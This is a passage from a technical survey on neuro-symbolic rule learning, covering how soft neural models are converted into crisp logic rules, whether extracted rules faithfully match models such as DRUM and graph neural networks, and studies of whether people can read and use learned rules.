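On harder tasks, making the rules crisp interfered with training. In Path the system must find the shortest route through a graph, and in Blocksworld it must rearrange blocks to match a target. Both need a curriculum that moves from small problems to larger ones. Once the system has settled on crisp rules for small problems, its weights hardly change, so it can't learn the next stage. If the weights stay soft throughout, the system solves every test problem, but Zimmer and colleagues could not convert it into a working crisp program. Stacking several systems, each frozen before the next one trains, produced crisp rules for Path that solved 73% of graphs with 10 nodes and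 24% of graphs with 50. For Blocksworld, they obtained good crisp rules only by stacking four systems and training them to imitate a policy that already worked.

### Splitting a rule instead of rounding it

Neural DNF models are named after disjunctive normal form, which in logic is an "or" of several "ands". They have one layer of soft "and" nodes and one of soft "or" nodes. An "and" node has a weight for each input, and the weight's sign shows whether the input should be true or false. To compute the node's total, the model ignores the signs, adds up the weights of the inputs with the wrong value, and subtracts twice that sum from the node's largest weight. The node counts as true if the total is above zero.

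*Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a node with five inputs whose weights have sizes 6, 6, 2, 2 and 2. The total is 6 when every input is right, and each wrong input lowers it by twice the size of its weight. If one heavy input is wrong, the total is 6 − 12 = −6, so the node is false. If one light input is wrong, the total is 6 − 4 = 2, so the node is still true. If two light inputs are wrong, the total is 6 − 8 = −2, so the node is false. The node therefore requires both heavy conditions and at least two of the three light ones, much like the model of relatives above.

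Thresholding, the usual method, drops weights below a cut-off and sets all the others to the same size. No cut-off gives a rule that matches the node here, which is true for four of the 32 possible inputs. If thresholding keeps all five weights, the rule requires all five conditions and is true for only one input. If it drops the light weights, the rule is true for eight.

The accuracy lost to thresholding varies widely in practice. *pix2rule* (2021), which introduced these models, notes that thresholding often causes the biggest drop in accuracy because it can amplify a small weight. In *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (2023), thresholding cut one model's test score from 0.991 to 0.227 on noise-free data generated from known rules. In three other synthetic tests in the same paper, the score changed by no more than 0.02.

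Baugh and colleagues instead split the node into several crisp rules. A rule may leave out a set of conditions if their weights add up to less than half the largest weight. In the example that limit is 3, so a rule can leave out any one light condition but not two. This gives three rules that together match the node exactly. Baugh and colleagues prove that such a set of rules exists for every "and" node if its inputs are definitely true or false.

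On ten classification datasets, thresholding lowered the F1 score by between 0.03 and 0.32, while splitting lowered it by at most 0.043. The difference was largest on the mushroom dataset, where thresholding lowered the score by 0.316 and splitting by 0.029. Splitting did slightly worse than thresholding on one dataset, on forest cover, where a neural network supplied the predicates. The time splitting takes grows exponentially with the number of inputs a node uses.

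The proof does not extend to the "or" nodes, because their inputs are the soft outputs of the "and" nodes. In one case that Baugh and colleagues describe, two "and" nodes output −0.52 and 0.54, which count as false and true. Given these values, the output of an "or" node counts as true. Replacing them with −1 and 1 keeps the first false and the second true, but the "or" node's output becomes false, because it depends on the size of the inputs as well as their sign.

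### Accuracy and agreement

The discretization gap is the difference in accuracy between a soft network and its crisp version. It doesn't measure fidelity, which is how often the two give the same answer. If each classifies 57 out of 100 images correctly, the gap is zero, but they could still disagree on as many as 86. They probably disagree on far fewer, because the crisp version is derived from the soft one, but we can't tell how many from the gap alone.

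The difference in accuracy between the soft and crisp versions of a network is the minimum share of images on which they disagree. In one of Yousefi and colleagues' experiments, a smaller network scored 100.0% on its CIFAR-10 training images both before and after argmax, so the two versions gave the same answers on practically all of them. On new images, the soft version scored 52.0% and the crisp one 50.7%, so they must have disagreed on at least 1.3% of those images.

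Even when converting a model to crisp rules improves its accuracy, the model's behaviour has changed. On a small breast-cancer dataset, the average F1 score of Baugh and colleagues' models rose from 0.718 to 0.765 after conversion. The difference is within the margin of error, so the crisp rules may not be better, but they did give some different answers.

The soft and crisp versions of a very small model can be compared on every input. Pavlov reports crisp formulas with no errors for logical functions of two, three and four inputs, where the largest truth table has 16 rows. Gerlach's smallest CIFAR-10 networks encode each image as 9,216 bits, which allows 2⁹²¹⁶ different inputs, so only a proof could show that the two versions always agree.

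### When the crisp version is the product

If a developer deploys the crisp version, nobody needs to show that it matches the soft model, which was only a step in making it. The system runs the rules themselves, so whatever a machine proves about them holds for the system's logic. This is a strong reason to prefer crisp deployment where assurance matters. Logic gate networks already work this way, since their speed comes from running the crisp gates. But crisp gates are not necessarily readable, and the 12-layer network above has about three million of them.

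Developers then have to repeat all testing on the crisp version. The model whose score fell from 0.991 to 0.227 would have passed any reasonable accuracy test just before thresholding. The soft model's results on rare or hostile inputs don't carry over either, because small differences in value can decide the answer in those cases.

The loss in performance from converting soft weights to crisp rules depends on the task. On most of the classification datasets that Baugh and colleagues used, F1 fell by less than 0.03, which many users would accept in exchange for definite rules. On Blocksworld, the standard training method produced no working crisp program. One compromise is to convert only part of the model. *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) describes a policy-learning system that makes each rule's conditions crisp but keeps probabilities on the actions in the rule's head. The deployed program is explicit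 but still partly random, so verifying it requires reasoning about probabilities as well as logic.

If a developer keeps using the soft model because it is more accurate, the crisp rules only describe it, possibly incorrectly. For example, the rules usually extracted from DRUM can fail to derive facts that the model predicts.

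## Whether extracted rules match what the model computes

Neural LP and DRUM predict by multiplying matrices. After training, a separate calculation produces a list of rules with confidence scores for each system. *DRUM* classes both systems as "fully-interpretable" because their predictions are "solely based on the logical rules". But when researchers at Oxford compared the rules with the predictions, they found that the rules could derive facts the model didn't predict, or miss most of the facts it did.

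### How DRUM scores a fact

Like Neural LP, DRUM represents each relation as a matrix and follows a chain of links by multiplying matrices. For each relation it has to predict, it gives every pair of entities x and y a score:

score(x, y) = vₓᵀ · ( Σᵢ Πⱼ Σₖ a(i, j, k) · Mₖ ) · v_y

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

1. Mₖ is the matrix of relation k. DRUM adds the reverse of every relation, plus a "stay" relation that links each entity to itself, so that a short chain can fill a fixed number of steps.
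2. At step j, DRUM blends all the matrices, using learned weights a(i, j, k) between 0 and 1.
3. It multiplies the blends for steps 1 to L, which follows every possible chain of L links at once.
4. It does this for N sub-models, each with its own weights, and adds the results.
5. The vectors vₓ and v_y pick out the entry for x and y. The model predicts the fact if this entry exceeds a threshold β.

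The sub-models are DRUM's main change to Neural LP. Suppose the data support two rules for "uncle":

```
uncle(X, Y) ← brother(X, Z), parent(Z, Y)
uncle(X, Y) ← husband(X, Z), aunt(Z, Y)
```

To represent both "a parent's brother" and "an aunt's husband", a single sub-model has to give weight to both "brother" and "husband" at the first step, and to both "parent" and "aunt" at the second. If all four weights are 0.5, each rule gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but so do two hybrids, "a parent's husband", who is a father or stepfather, and "an aunt's brother", who may also be the father. *DRUM* proves that a single sub-model can't avoid such hybrids, and that enough sub-models can represent any set of chain rules without them. Two annotators found fewer errors among DRUM's top rules than among Neural LP's, but they judged whether the rules were true of families, not whether they described the model.

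To extract a rule, DRUM multiplies the weights along its chain and adds the results from all the sub-models:

confidence(r) = Σᵢ a(i, 1, k₁) × a(i, 2, k₂) × … × a(i, L, k_L)

A rule shorter than L has several possible positions for its "stay" steps, and DRUM uses the position with the highest value. It then lists every rule whose confidence exceeds a cut-off γ.

This looks like the scoring formula, but it omits a factor. Wang and colleagues prove that the score is equal to

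score(x, y) = Σᵣ weight(r) × matches(r, x, y)

where matches(r, x, y) is the number of different ways to satisfy the rule's body between x and y. Yang and colleagues had described Neural LP's score as the sum of the confidences of the rules that imply an answer, which would count each rule once. Their matrix formula counts a rule once for every path that satisfies it.

A smaller mismatch arises because a rule's weight in the score sums over all positions of the "stay" steps, while its confidence uses only the best one. For example, if a two-step model gives "parent" and "stay" a weight of 0.5 each at both steps, a single parent fact contributes 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to the score, but the matching rule has a confidence of only 0.25. If the prediction threshold and the confidence cut-off are both 0.4, the model makes the prediction, but the extracted list has no rule for it. Summing over the positions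 when computing confidence could fix this mismatch, but not the counting mismatch.

### Two flu contacts

Wang and colleagues illustrate the counting with a model that suggests diagnoses. The model has one sub-model and two steps. The weight is 1 on "contact" at the first step and on "diagnose" at the second, all other weights are 0, and the threshold is 1.5. Alice's score for flu is therefore the number of people she has met who have flu, and the model predicts flu only if that score is at least two.

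The only chain rule with any weight is this one, with a confidence of 1:

```
diagnose(X, Y) ← contact(X, Z), diagnose(Z, Y)
```

If the cut-off is below 1, the list contains this rule, which wrongly derives flu after a single contact. Otherwise, the list is empty and the model's predictions have no explanation.

Adding a second contact to the body doesn't help, because ordinary Datalog lets two variables stand for the same person. If Z1 and Z2 are both Bob, then "Alice met Z1, who has flu, and met Z2, who has flu" is true after one contact. The rule needs an extra condition that the two are different:

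```
diagnose(X, Y) ← contact(X, Z1), contact(X, Z2), Z1 ≠ Z2,
                 diagnose(Z1, Y), diagnose(Z2, Y)
```

| Flu patients Alice has met | Score | Model | Chain rule | Rule with Z1 ≠ Z2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | no flu | no flu | no flu |
| 1 | 1 | no flu | flu (wrong) | no flu |
| 2 | 2 | flu | flu | flu |
| 5 | 5 | flu | flu | flu |

No ordinary Datalog program can match this model, however many rules it has. The argument comes from an earlier analysis of Neural LP in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022). Suppose some program did match the flu model. Alice has met Bob and Carl, who both have flu, so the program derives flu for Alice. Now replace Carl's name with Bob's throughout the data. Every rule that applied before still applies, since Datalog can't require two people to be different (if the program mentions Carl,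 give him a name it doesn't mention). The program therefore still derives flu for Alice, who has now met only one patient. The model doesn't derive flu for her, so the program doesn't match it.

The rule with the inequality also reveals a weakness that isn't visible in the chain rule. Both the rule and the model treat every distinct name as a different person, so if a clinic's records list Bob under two spellings, both count him as two contacts.

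### What the cut-off guarantees

Tena Cucala and colleagues proved two theorems about Neural LP, and Wang and colleagues proved their counterparts for DRUM. The first theorem is that the extracted rules are sound whenever the cut-off γ is at least as high as the model's threshold β. The score is a sum of non-negative terms, so if one rule's confidence exceeds the threshold, the total must exceed it too. With a lower cut-off, the rules can be unsound. The second theorem is that some models, like the one in the flu example, have no faithful Datalog program. Changing the cut-off or improving the extraction algorithm can't solve that problem as long as the output is ordinary Datalog.

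Wang and colleagues then prove that Datalog with inequalities is enough to write a program that is faithful to the model on every possible dataset. Their algorithm for writing it first finds the most matches of each chain that it needs to count. If a chain has weight 0.0004 and the threshold is 0.001, three matches exceed the threshold on their own, so the algorithm doesn't need to count beyond three. It then goes through every combination of counts for all the chains and writes a rule for each combination whose total exceeds the threshold.

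The number of combinations makes this impractical. One of the benchmark graphs, WN18RR v1, has nine relations. With their reverses, these form 18 chains of length one and 324 of length two. If every chain has some weight, even counting each one only as present or absent leaves 2³⁴² combinations, a 103-digit number.

A second algorithm avoids the explosion by covering only one dataset. For each fact that the model predicts there, it finds the paths between the two entities, counts them by type, and writes a rule that requires at least that many of each type, up to the number that could affect the prediction. The algorithm took less than three minutes on every benchmark. Its rules are sound on any dataset, but complete only for the one that produced them. An auditor could use them to get a correct reason for each of last month's diagnoses, but not to find everything the model would predict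 for next month's patients. The rules can also be long, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they may be hard to interpret.

### Under 7% of predictions

The theorems don't establish whether counting matters much in practice. If most predictions came from a single strong rule, sound extraction would capture nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues tested this on 12 knowledge graphs with four thresholds each. They set the cut-off equal to the threshold, which gives the largest rule list that the theorem guarantees to be sound. The rules never derived more than 6.25% of the facts that DRUM predicted, and in five of the 48 tests they derived none.

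Tena Cucala and colleagues had found the same problem in Neural LP. On graphs drawn from Freebase and NELL, two large collections of general facts, the sound rules often covered less than 3% of predictions. On graphs of word meanings, they typically covered 5% to 30%. Coverage is low partly because a rule's confidence in a three-step Neural LP model is the product of seven weights, most of them below 0.5, and 0.5⁷ is about 0.008. Few rules can therefore pass a cut-off of 0.01 or higher alone, although many weak rules and repeated matches can pass it together.

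Based on these figures, deploying DRUM's sound rules in place of the soft model would make fidelity irrelevant but lose at least 93% of the model's predictions. Lowering the cut-off would recover some of them, but the rules might then derive facts that the model rejects.

### Models that cannot count

The alternative is to change the model so that ordinary rules can describe it. Tena Cucala and colleagues replaced every sum in Neural LP with a maximum, which makes a fact's score the value of its single best path. Since each prediction then comes from one rule whose confidence exceeds the threshold, listing all such rules gives a faithful program. The modified system, max-Neural-LP, performed about as well as the original on the benchmarks.

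Wang and colleagues did the same to DRUM in two stages. SMDRUM takes the maximum within each sub-model but still adds the sub-models together. It can't count flu contacts, because Alice's score would be 1 whether she had met one patient or ten, but it can combine different kinds of evidence. For example, with one sub-model for "has a symptom of flu", another for "has met someone with flu" and a threshold of 1.5, it predicts flu only if both hold. Ordinary Datalog can express such rules, but extracting all of them still takes exponential time.

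MMDRUM takes the maximum across sub-models as well. This makes extraction fast, because each rule is a single chain and the program only has to list the chains whose weight exceeds the threshold. But the model can no longer represent rules that require two separate conditions on the same pair, such as "X is a citizen of Y if X was born in Y and lives in Y".

The price varies widely. These are F1 scores, as percentages, on five of the 13 datasets:

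| Dataset | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WN18RR v2 (word meanings) | 75.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 |
| NELL-995 v1 (general facts) | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 |
| NELL-995 v4 (general facts) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| FB15k-237 v4 (general facts) | 58.7 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| Family (relatives) | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

MMDRUM scored more than six points below DRUM on five datasets, including all four graphs of word meanings. On seven others it came within two points of DRUM, and on Family it did better. On WN18RR v2, only 57% of MMDRUM's positive predictions were correct, compared with all of DRUM's. This may be because DRUM could require several weak pieces of evidence together before predicting a fact, while MMDRUM had to accept or reject each piece alone. On NELL-995 v1, by contrast, MMDRUM made no false predictions but found only 19% of the true facts, compared with DRUM's 76%.

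On Family, SMDRUM's extra expressive power may have done harm. Many of the rules it learned there that MMDRUM could not express looked irrelevant to Wang and colleagues, who suspect overfitting. Under one such rule, X is Y's sister if X is the sister of one of Y's sisters and, unnecessarily, Y is a brother of one of X's siblings.

A developer can measure how much performance the restriction loses in a given domain by training models with and without it, which takes little compute at this scale. If the restricted model does as well, there is little reason to prefer a model whose extracted rules only approximate what it computes.

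### Predictions that new facts can cancel

Graph neural networks are another popular way to fill in missing facts. Each entity starts with a vector that records its known properties, and each layer of the network updates that vector using the neighbours' vectors. R-GCN, an influential 2018 design, learns separate weights for each relation, and these weights can be negative.

Negative weights cause a more basic conflict with Datalog than counting does. Adding facts in Datalog can add conclusions but never remove them, while in a network with negative weights an added fact can lower a score and cancel a prediction. Suppose the facts in a rule's body give a score of 5, the threshold is 1, and every extra neighbour of a certain kind contributes −0.01. With 401 such neighbours the score is 0.99, so the prediction disappears even though the rule's body still holds, which makes the rule unsound.

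*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* uses this argument to test trained networks. For each predicate, the test checks whether some kind of neighbour can lower the score without limit. If so, no Datalog rule with that predicate in its head can be sound. The experiments included six datasets that the researchers had filled with the consequences of known rules as simple as "if R(X, Y) then S(X, Y)". The networks were 92% to 99.7% accurate on these datasets, but the test ruled out sound rules for every predicate in every network.

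This result shows that high accuracy on data generated by a rule is no evidence that the network follows the rule in all circumstances. That matters most where someone might deliberately add facts to cancel a prediction. But soundness covers every possible dataset, so a rule could fail this standard and still predict the network's answers on all the data it is ever given. The counterexample might require an entity with hundreds of unusual neighbours that no real graph contains. The paper proposes relaxed definitions of soundness as future work.

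The remedy is to set every negative weight to zero after each training step. Added facts can then never lower a score, which also makes soundness easy to check. To test the grandparent rule, a program builds a dataset containing only the two parent facts and checks whether the network predicts the grandparent fact. If it does, the network will also predict that fact in any larger dataset containing the same two parent facts. The program also has to try the cases in which some of the three people are the same, so checking the rule for all datasets takes 27 short runs.

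On the datasets with planted rules, the restricted networks were usually more accurate than the unrestricted ones. All the planted rules were sound for the network on two of the six datasets, and 52% to 98% were sound on the other four. But some patterns depend on the absence of a fact, such as "an employee is available if she has no project". On a dataset that mixed such patterns with ordinary rules, removing all negative weights cut accuracy from 89% to 67%. Keeping some negative weights raised accuracy to 70%, but reduced the share of planted ordinary rules that were sound from 52% to 30%.

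### Scoring functions and averages

These results applied to networks that could predict a link only between entities that already appeared together in some fact. Most practical systems instead compute a vector for each entity and pass pairs of vectors to a scoring function. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) extended the method to such systems. The method works with scoring functions built from multiplication and addition, such as RESCAL and DistMult, if their parameters are never negative. It does not work with functions that measure distance, such as TransE, because raising a number in one vector can move it further from the other and lower the score. With suitable functions, performance fell slightly or improved, and Morris and colleagues could extract many sound rules. For some classes of these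 models, the paper also gives procedures that produce a fully faithful Datalog program.

Networks that average over neighbours are harder to capture in rules. R-GCN's original description allows averaging, but the 2024 analysis assumed a plain sum. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) studies averaging networks without negative weights and describes one that gives an entity a property exactly when at least half of its neighbours have it. First-order logic can't express that condition, even though it also allows "not" and "for all". Datalog with inequalities can't either, because it never withdraws a conclusion when facts are added, while a new neighbour without the property can cancel the network's prediction.

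Averaging also dilutes evidence. If a rule depends on one neighbour having a certain property, adding enough neighbours without it brings the average arbitrarily close to its value when no neighbour has the property. Morris and Horrocks prove that, within a broad class of rules that never withdraw a conclusion, a rule can be sound for an averaging network only if simpler rules that ignore the neighbours' properties are sound too. On a dataset with many consequences of symmetry rules ("if R(X, Y) then R(Y, X)"), the averaging networks had almost no sound rules in this class, although they classified every test example correctly. Networks that summed over neighbours recovered all the rules planted in that dataset. Morris and Horrocks suggest that networks using sums or maximums may be preferable when provable soundness is needed.

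The few sound rules they found were useful for debugging. On a synthetic dataset about universities, the networks were 91.5% accurate, but one of the sound rules was that everything is a publication. Publications in that dataset have no incoming links, so the network had to recognise them from almost no evidence. Its weights could not be negative, so no combination of facts could give an entity a lower score than having no evidence. As a result, the network classified students and departments as publications too.

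## Whether people can read the learned rules

People can usually read a short rule if its predicates have familiar names, but predicting what a whole set of rules will derive, or spotting a harmful rule in the set, takes different skills. Papers on rule learning often call their rules readable without testing any of these skills. In the few experiments that tested people, learned rules sometimes improved their performance and sometimes worsened it.

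### Programs with unnamed parts

The programs that ∂ILP learns are short. This one finds the numbers divisible by 3:

```
target(X) ← zero(X)
target(X) ← target(Y), pred1(Y, X)
pred1(X, Y) ← succ(X, Z), pred2(Z, Y)
pred2(X, Y) ← succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y)
```

Here succ(X, Y) means that Y is the next number after X, and target is the predicate that ∂ILP has to learn. ∂ILP invented pred1 and pred2, and their names are meaningless, so the reader has to work out what they do. pred2 takes two steps of succ, so it means "two greater", and pred1 adds one more step, so it means "three greater". The program therefore starts from 0 and keeps adding 3.

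Evans and Grefenstette built the system that wrote this four-rule program, but they get the order of the arguments backwards when they explain it. They write that pred1(X, Y) is true if X is three greater than Y, but under the rules Y is the greater number. They make the same mistake with pred2 and with the "five greater" predicate that ∂ILP invented for Buzz. The mistake did no damage, because the facts they passed from Fizz to Buzz have the right order. But if someone rewrote pred1 to match the explanation, the program would count down from 0 and find no other multiples of 3.

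A reader can sometimes get rid of invented predicates by substituting their definitions:

```
target(X) ← target(Y), succ(Y, A), succ(A, B), succ(B, X)
```

∂ILP cannot produce this rule because it allows only two conditions per rule. Substitution also fails when an invented predicate refers to itself, as in the program that ∂ILP learned for finding the points of a graph that lie on a cycle:

```
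target(X) ← pred(X, X)
pred(X, Y) ← edge(X, Y)
pred(X, Y) ← pred(X, Z), pred(Z, Y)
```

Here pred(X, Y) means that some path leads from X to Y. Readers who have seen the ancestor rules will probably recognise the pattern, but others will have to trace a few examples by hand.

### Judging rules one at a time

Rules about families avoid the naming problem because everyone knows the predicates. *DRUM* reports a small test on a dataset of about 3,000 relatives. Two computer science students read lists of rules from DRUM and Neural LP, sorted by confidence, without knowing which system had produced which list. They marked the first rule in each list that they thought was wrong. The table gives the number of correct rules before that point:

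| Relation | Neural LP | DRUM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Father | 2 | 5 |
| Sister | 3 | 10 |
| Uncle | 6 | 6 |

Some of Neural LP's errors are easy to spot. Two of its top three rules for "son" are wrong, and so are two of its top three for "wife". The second-ranked rule for "son" makes anyone's brother their son. It ranks that high because it shares the condition "brother" with the top rule, which makes a son's brother a son too. Rules with high confidence scores therefore still need checking.

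Other errors are easier to miss. *DRUM* contrasts its own top rules with these mistakes, but one of its top three rules for "brother" classifies two people as brothers if both are nephews of the same person, even though they could be cousins. The rule is probably right often enough to earn a high score, and a quick reader might accept it for the same reason.

The test shows that people can catch some bad rules when the rules have at most two conditions and concern a subject they know well. It covered only three relations. The count stops at the first error, so it doesn't measure the quality of the rest of the list. The same students might have struggled with UMLS, whose rules are about diseases and drugs.

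### Short rules that claim too much

Wei, Li and colleagues (2021) observed that researchers had measures for a model's predictions but none for the quality of its rules. They proposed "saturation", the product of two shares. The first is the share of known facts that the rule can derive. The second is the share of paths between two related entities that follow the rule, averaged over the known facts. If a rule derives 80 of 100 known facts and half the paths follow it on average, its saturation is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

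Saturation doesn't penalise false conclusions. The rule "a parent's parent is a grandmother" can derive every known grandmother whose family links are on record, but it also labels every grandfather a grandmother.

A stricter test uses rules that the researchers planted in the data themselves. In *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023) generated rules from common patterns, applied them to a graph of general facts, and added most of the conclusions to the training data. Some of the rules are nonsense, such as "if X speaks Y, then X is located in Y", so common sense doesn't help find them. Liu and colleagues then checked the output of AnyBURL and RuleN, two systems that learn rules by counting patterns in the data instead of by gradient descent. In the table, "stated" means a system listed the planted rule itself, and "implied"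 means the planted rule follows from the rules it listed.

| Planted pattern | AnyBURL: stated | AnyBURL: implied | RuleN: stated | RuleN: implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If R(X, Y), then R(Y, X) | 96% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| If R(X, Y), then S(X, Y) | 95.5% | 99% | 69.5% | 99% |
| If R(X, Y) and S(Y, Z), then T(X, Z) | 34% | 95% | 23% | 92% |
| If R(X, Y) and S(X, Y), then T(X, Y) | 0% | 90.5% | 0% | 97.5% |
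| Four links in a loop imply a fifth | 0% | 89.5% | 0% | 73.5% |

The high "implied" figures in the last two rows are misleading. Neither system can write a rule of the form "X is Y's mother if X is Y's parent and X gave birth to Y". They tend to learn a simpler rule, such as "X is Y's mother if X is Y's parent". This implies the planted rule because it covers all the same cases, but it also covers fathers. On the loop pattern, AnyBURL found 99.9% of the true facts in the test, but only 58% of its positive predictions were correct. Half the test facts were true, so predicting "true" every time would have been correct 50% of the time.

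Neural LP and DRUM were not part of this comparison, but they couldn't express the mother rule either, because they learn only chains. In all these systems, the wrong rule is shorter and easier to read than the right one, so measuring comprehensibility by the number of conditions would rate the wrong rule higher.

The right rules may also be hard to find in the output. Liu and colleagues say the rule sets are very large because both systems also learn patterns from the original graph that are unrelated to the planted rules. The graph has 237 relations, each of which can be followed in either direction, so there are 474², or about 225,000, possible two-step rules for each relation. Most would never appear in the output, but reading even 10,000 rules at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours.

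### When rules help people and when they harm

Size matters less if people can use the rules, and there is evidence that they can when the programs are small. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* credits the 2018 experiments by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues with the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. Participants could not reliably work out a relation from examples alone, but they could apply it to new cases after seeing the definition that an ILP system had learned.

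Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that this benefit has limits. They first ran three trials with noughts and crosses, which showed no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played well. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns to claim nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The possible wins match the lines in noughts and crosses, but players are less likely to recognise them.

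An ILP system learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The two-move rule uses a "pair", which is two of the three territories needed for a win, with the third still free. Under this rule, the player makes a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none, so the opponent can block only one. The three-move rule builds on this one and amounts to seven rules when written in full.

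All participants answered 15 test questions, practised on nine more with the correct answers shown, and then answered another 15. One group also saw explanations of the practice questions, in words and pictures, based on the learned rules. The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online who had middling scores on the first test, with 29 in each group:

- On one-move wins, the explanations made no clear difference.
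- On two-move wins, the group with explanations did better (p = 0.028).
- On three-move wins, the groups started level and the group with explanations ended up worse (p = 0.005).

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect.

Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to the number of programs a learner would have to search through. Their model of the game has four rule templates, two predicates and at most two conditions per rule. This allows 4ⁿ × 2³ⁿ = 32ⁿ programs of n rules, or about a thousand programs of two rules, a million of four and 34 billion of seven. Based on participants' written descriptions of their strategies, Ai and colleagues put the limit of this search at about two rules for the online group and four for a small group of students. Someone who absorbs only part of a seven-rule strategy may play worse than someone who has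 worked out a simpler one.

They also argue that a rule helps only if it saves effort. Applying the rule for a one-move win takes as much work as looking for the winning move, which would explain why that rule didn't help.

The written descriptions were poor. Among online participants who had seen the explanations, only 2 of 37 descriptions of two-move wins met the standard for a good answer, compared with 1 of 33 among those who had not. None of the 86 descriptions of three-move wins from any group met it. The explanations for two-move wins improved people's play, but few people could describe the strategy afterwards.

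These results come from one game and a small, selected sample. The limits of two and four rules are rough estimates from the same data they are meant to explain. But the experiment shows that a correct set of rules, translated into plain language and pictures, can leave people worse off than practice alone would.

### Explanations written by language models

In those experiments, people had turned the learned rules into explanations by hand. In 2025, Muggleton and colleagues tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could do it. The task was to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test splits the possible faults evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven gives 0.54 bits.

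An ILP system learned this strategy as a logic program, and several language models translated the program into English. Three language models, two of which had also generated some of the translations, rated them higher than the handwritten explanations that had helped people in earlier studies.

Human participants who saw the language models' explanations did no better than those who learned alone, while short explanations by experts helped people who had started with higher scores. Factual errors are unlikely to be the reason, because the researchers had checked the explanations before using them. They had also rejected some highly rated explanations that made the critical error of ignoring the circuit's structure. The ratings therefore did not predict whether an explanation was correct or would help anyone.

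### Whether a plausible name is a correct one

Language models can also suggest names for invented predicates. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took familiar logic programs, replaced some names with placeholders, and asked seven models to suggest new ones. Four models and 14 people scored the suggestions. The two best models correctly named all five family relations and 15 of 16 arithmetic predicates.

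The mistakes were often plausible. For the predicate "divisor", three of the seven models suggested some version of "divisible by", which reverses the relation, since 3 is a divisor of 12 but 12 is divisible by 3. The judge models preferred the wrong name, while the people as a group preferred the right one. Evans and Grefenstette similarly reversed a relation when they explained pred1.

People accepted some wrong names too. When the correct name was "parent", 4 of the 14 gave full marks to "ancestor" and another 4 gave it half marks. All parents are ancestors, but a reader who relied on that name would expect the predicate to cover grandparents as well.

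Even a name that the researchers accepted can mislead. In one program, an ILP system invented a predicate for places joined by an ordinary road or a one-way street. Two models called it "is connected", which Gentili and colleagues counted as correct. But "connected" suggests that people can drive in both directions, and a one-way street allows only one.

The method failed on 24 predicates from Mutagenesis, a real dataset of chemical compounds. Gentili and colleagues could not easily tell whether the suggested names were meaningful, and concluded that a chemist would have to decide. This test was unusually hard because they had hidden almost all the original names. Most of the models date from early 2025 or before, and some were small. Today's models are much more capable and would probably avoid many of these mistakes.

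Someone still has to check the names, which is fairly easy with logic programs because they can be run. Listing the first few facts for pred1 gives (0, 3), (1, 4) and (2, 5), which shows that the second number is greater. The same check would catch the wrong name "divisible by". It works less well when a wrong name fits every example tried. For example, the rule that makes two nephews brothers would pass on any family without cousins.

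### Looking for a dangerous rule

None of these experiments asked people to find a harmful rule in a long list. The students who read DRUM's rules came closest, but they judged each rule separately, and some dangers arise only from rules in combination. Suppose a hospital's door system has learned these two:

```
may_open(X, R) ← works_in(X, R)
works_in(X, R) ← covers_for(X, Y), works_in(Y, R)
```

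Suppose a system learns two reasonable-sounding rules: staff may open the rooms they work in, and anyone who covers for a colleague counts as working in that colleague's rooms. If a cleaner covers for a porter, and the porter sometimes covers for a pharmacist, the cleaner may open the drug store. A reader could fully understand both rules and still miss this, because it depends on who covers for whom.

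A computer can find the problem by running the rules on the staff records and listing everyone who may open the drug store. This works however many rules there are and whatever the invented predicates are called. The list is reliable only if the rules directly control the doors, since rules extracted from a soft model can miss most of what it predicts, as DRUM's sound rules did. Someone also has to think to check the drug store, but that is much easier than reading 10,000 rules.

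## Extracting rules from ordinary neural networks

DRUM and similar systems are built around rules. Most neural networks contain no such rules, but for more than thirty years researchers have tried to describe these networks by extracting rules after training. They have repeatedly found that short lists of rules are readable but often don't match the network's outputs, while lists that match more closely tend to be too long to read.

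Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, distinguish two main ways to extract rules. Decompositional methods turn the weights of each unit into a rule. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its outputs on many inputs.

### Reading rules off single units

A unit in a neural network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. An obvious way to turn this into rules is to list every set of inputs that is just enough to activate the unit. Each set becomes a conjunction, such as "A and B and C". But the number of sets to check doubles with every extra input.

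Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, compared a method of this type, SUBSET, with one of their own that looks for M-of-N rules. An M-of-N rule holds when at least M of its N conditions hold. Take a unit with a threshold of 11 and seven inputs, four with weights near 1.1 and three with weights near 6.1. One heavy input and all four light ones add up to only 10.5, while two heavy inputs alone add up to 12.2. The light inputs never matter, and the unit computes "at least 2 of the 3 heavy inputs". Towell and Shavlik's method finds such rules as follows:

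1. It groups inputs with similar weights and gives each member of a group the group's average weight.
2. It drops groups that cannot change whether the unit is active, and groups that made no difference on any training example.
3. It retrains the thresholds, with the weights fixed, to repair the damage.
4. It writes a rule for each unit and simplifies it where possible.

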